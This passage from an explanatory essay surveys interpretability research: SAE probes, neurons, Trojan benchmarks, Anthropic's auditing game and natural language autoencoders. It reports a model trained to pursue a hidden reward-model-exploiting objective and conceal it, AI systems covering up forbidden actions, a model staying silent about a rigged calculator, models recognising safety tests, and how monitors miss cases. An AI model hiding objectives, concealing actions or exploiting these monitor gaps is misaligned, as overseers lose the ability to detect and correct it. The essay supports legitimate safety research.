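- They reduced the training data, in the extreme case to two examples.
- They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested probes on text that differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language.

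SAE probes had no consistent advantage under any of these conditions. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding them to the candidate methods made no meaningful difference on average, even though they scored best on validation data for up to 40 datasets. Validation data is a poor guide when labels are flipped or the text is unfamiliar, so in those cases the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

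SAEs initially looked better at some related tasks, such as detecting properties spread over a whole text. An SAE probe can use the highest value that each latent reaches anywhere in the text, and in some settings this beat a linear probe on the last token. But the SAE probe was using much more of the text, and it had no systematic advantage over a probe that uses attention to combine information from all the tokens.

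The team also used SAEs to find faults in datasets. In a standard grammar dataset, one latent identified grammatical sentences about as accurately as the official labels did, because many of those labels were wrong. The team could find similar problems without an SAE, by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

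Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in users' requests, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests with one set of jailbreaks, then tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better to the unfamiliar data, for much the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues.

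The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent scored lower, even after further training of the SAEs on chat conversations improved the results. Probes on five or more latents came close to the linear probe but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One cause was that the SAE lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The lost information mattered mainly on unfamiliar data, so a test on familiar data alone would not have revealed the problem.

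The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe benefited from a data correction that the team made after inspecting SAE latents, before the final test. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a latent for question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, based on the probing result and other evidence. It did not describe any single negative result as strong evidence, but other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The few clear successes came from narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. The team still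 considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of this reasoning, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the results show that the task did not need interpretability, not that SAEs are a poor interpretability method. Marks would prefer tests in which people use their understanding of the latents, for instance by deleting the ones that track an irrelevant property. Marks and colleagues had done this to stop a classifier from using gender to predict someone's profession, without any examples labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the success less impressive.

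A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot. The reconstruction test supports this reply, because the SAEs in that test were missing relevant information, though Marks may be right about a perfect SAE.

### Neurons as a simpler alternative

Researchers built SAEs because they thought neurons were too confusing to read directly. In autumn 2026 several researchers challenged that assumption. If they are right, neurons can be used without labelled examples, which is the main advantage of SAEs, and without any extra training. However, neurons exist only in some layers, while an SAE can be fitted to activations anywhere in the model.

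In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence. The essay divides each neuron into two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activity. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their tiny model a score of 0.

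Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a list of the neuron's strongest examples might look like a random mixture.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, make a related case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model is active on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

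*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion post, compares neurons with trained tools. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading each one's description, the passages that activated it most and the concepts it added to the output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also usually do worse than such classifiers at detection. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. This result is more striking, but most trained directions fell far behind prompting in AxBench, so neurons that match trained methods may still steer less well than a prompt.

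Tigges and colleagues, whose paper accompanies Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons matter at a time in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than AxBench's, which included words used in the wrong sense.

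*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model needed per token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining how a large model handles one token could take hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

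The claim that most neurons have one main job is a hypothesis. Cammarata bases the 90% figure on preliminary audits and says it depends on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs but did not study what they mean. It plans a separate labelling study to test the figure.

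## Whether interpretability finds hidden problems in models

In AxBench and similar comparisons, researchers chose a concept and measured how well each tool detected or steered it. Someone checking a model for hidden faults does not know which concept to choose. The 2027 goal to "reliably detect most model problems" depends on the harder task of finding problems without a person naming each one first.

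### Casper's test of usefulness

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, proposed judging interpretability by tasks of this kind in early 2023, months before SAEs became popular. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a twelve-post series, he noted that one database already held more than 5,000 interpretability papers, but engineers rarely used the tools on real problems. Casper told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, that interpretability was good for finding bugs and guiding fixes.

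Casper judged an interpretation by how useful it was. Suppose a neuron in an image network looks like a dog detector. A picture of what activates the neuron only suggests a hypothesis. Seeing the neuron respond to photos of dogs is better evidence but still weak, since the neuron could be doing something more complicated that correlates with dogs. The evidence becomes convincing when the researcher uses the interpretation, such as by removing the neuron and checking the effect on the network. He accepted three kinds of demonstration: predicting how a model will handle interesting new inputs, controlling the model through guided edits, and replacing it with a simpler program that does the same job.

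He argued that most of the field stopped well short of this, relying on intuition or on measures that each team invented for its own paper. He looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and judged that none of the four tied its method to anything of practical value. That is a tiny sample, but he made similar complaints about safety researchers, who he thought depended on hand-picked examples and toy models. He wanted shared benchmarks built on useful tasks.

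Several readers objected that basic research can be worthwhile long before it produces a tool. One argued that superposition blocked the usual ways of interpreting a network, so it made sense for Anthropic to work on that first. Another, commenting on *EIS V*, one of the posts in the series, expected a deep understanding of small mechanisms to be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but "a little hand-wavy". A later essay from Stanford, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives examples of such benefits, including better designs for language and vision models. These examples are good evidence that the field has produced something useful, but improving a model's design is different from finding problems in a finished model.

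### The Trojan benchmark

Casper and colleagues also built a benchmark of the kind he had asked for, by planting 12 Trojans in image classifiers. A Trojan is a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker that makes the network mislabel any photo it appears in. The trigger may be absent from the test data, in which case studying the network's mistakes on that data won't reveal it. Most interpretability tools won't reveal it either, because they explain how a network handles inputs that somebody already has.

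The team tested nine methods that generate new images to show what a network responds to. People used the images to try to identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, they succeeded less than half the time on average. Three of the four versions of feature visualisation, a well-known technique, did poorly. People did best overall when they saw the output of all nine methods. A real audit would be harder because auditors would not have a list of answers that included the right one.

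Casper thought the result mattered beyond image classifiers. He considered detecting deception and detecting Trojans very similar technical problems, because a deceptive model might also behave well until it encounters a trigger its developers failed to find.

He applied the same standard to SAEs in May 2024, when he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which came out later that month and covered Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but said it had fallen short of his expectations. He was starting to worry that "safety washing", or research that mainly makes a company look responsible, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. One commenter shared some of these concerns but was willing to give Anthropic another year to test its method. The commenter added that outsiders could run some of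 the missing experiments but could not have trained SAEs at that scale.

### Discovering concepts nobody has named

In 2025 Peng and colleagues argued that people should use SAEs, which need no labels, to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. On this view, the negative results from AxBench and DeepMind are correct, but they concern acting on known concepts, for which SAEs were never the best tool.

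AxBench gave every method the concept at the start, so its results don't show whether SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts. To test that, SAEs should be compared with other ways of discovering them, such as asking a language model to read the same transcripts and list anything odd, or searching the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find mislabelled sentences in a dataset, but they could find similar faults with an ordinary probe. A fair test would hide something in a model and compare people or programs that search for it with and without an SAE.

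### The auditing game of 2025

The exercise that Amodei described in his essay came close to such a test. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective of doing whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The developers first added made-up documents to the training text, including some about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

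Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its developers had done, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them their methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

This was the kind of evidence Casper had asked for, but it does not isolate what SAEs contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. A later experiment by Bricken and colleagues helps to separate the SAE's contribution from the data's. AI agents did the auditing, and they could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data left out the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that the first SAE may have been working as a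 complicated search engine for incriminating text. That would still be useful to a developer who has the data, but much less so if the problem came from a few rare documents or from no particular document.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbaliser, receives an activation x in place of a word and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the error

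‖x − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. This resembles the first term of an SAE's loss, with a piece of text in place of the list of latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it writes several texts for one activation and training makes the ones with a smaller error more likely.

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries alone, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. To check whether the texts carried information in a private code, the team also paraphrased them,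 shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or other languages to English prompts. In one transcript, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian before the prompt had reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

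In a second case, the researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's explanation, the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The team checked this with an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how SAE latents influence an output, and the graph supported the explanation. SAEs therefore helped in this case by providing a second source of evidence.

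These cases meet Casper's standard better than a plausible label does, because the interpretations led to predictions that the team could check. In both cases, though, the researchers had already seen the odd behaviour, so the NLA helped them diagnose a known problem. Amodei's goal also requires finding problems that nobody has noticed.

Interpretability has found signs that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. If a model has worked out that it is in a safety test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, and did not. Its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates a model's activations into text, produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate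 me". Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations.

No one can check directly what the model had concluded, so the team tested the measure by changing the conditions. Signs of awareness became more common when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. The percentages are somewhat arbitrary, though, because the team read the NLA's texts for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if even one text referred to a test. On the blackmail test, this method found awareness less often than the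 model openly stated it, so it missed some cases.

The most serious weakness of NLAs is that they produce false claims. One text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from a prompt that did not contain it. False claims about the prompt were common and did not become noticeably rarer with training. Claims were more often right when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several tokens rather than appearing once. These patterns come from claims about the prompt, which can be checked by reading it. Nobody knows how well they hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for using the tool. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activation does not contain, which a probe or an SAE is much less able to do.

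NLAs also take a lot of computing power. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of text, so it is impractical to use them on every token of a long transcript.

### The auditing game with new tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the auditing game with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the made-up documents. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the model's odd habits. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools.

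SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits. This counts against the defence that SAEs are useful for discovery, because the agent was looking for a concept that nobody had given it in advance. However, the result comes from only one model and one SAE, and an SAE trained on different data had helped before.

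The NLA result also has limits. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a representation of reward-model bias. The output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, since they thought the old rules undervalued it. This change is defensible, but it favours tools that produce such evidence. Simple text search is also hard to beat when the training data is available and the auditor knows roughly what to search for. When the agent could search only the early training text, which contained the made-up documents, it often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA added nothing.

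Examining neurons may be another way to find hidden problems. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model, one trained further for a particular purpose, with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with planted problems, including backdoors, which are much like Casper's Trojans. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The method doesn't need an SAE, but it needs a copy of the model from before the problem arose.

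### How the laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards Casper's position in 2025. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up its focus on ambitious reverse-engineering. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where its skills gave it an advantage, and measure its progress empirically.

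Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey gives two practical reasons for it. First, AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Second, models' written reasoning was becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that sees only the text may miss more.

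Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on such translation tools. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is understandable if their output, like the NLA's, tends to include fabricated details. So interpretability has become part of Anthropic's everyday safety work, but mainly through tools other than the SAEs that made the field popular.

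### What reliable detection would require

Serious problems are rare in ordinary use, so even a monitor with a high detection rate can raise mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 out of a million transcripts are bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It flags 90 bad transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless transcript in 11,000.

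The invented rates are fairly close to those of a real monitor that uses no interpretability. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures exclude harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, so the true rates could be lower.

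A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves 81 bad transcripts and about 100 harmless ones flagged, which people could read in a few days. But it also raises the number of missed bad transcripts from 10 to 19. Two monitors that use the same activations may make the same mistakes, and then the second one helps less.

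Auditing a whole model raises a similar problem. If an agent with an NLA finds the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 72% to 80% chance of finding it at least once. But on average, eight or nine of the ten reports would miss it. In a real audit, nobody would already know the objective and be able to pick out the correct report. The game also used a single model with a planted flaw, so its win rate does not measure how often an agent would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.
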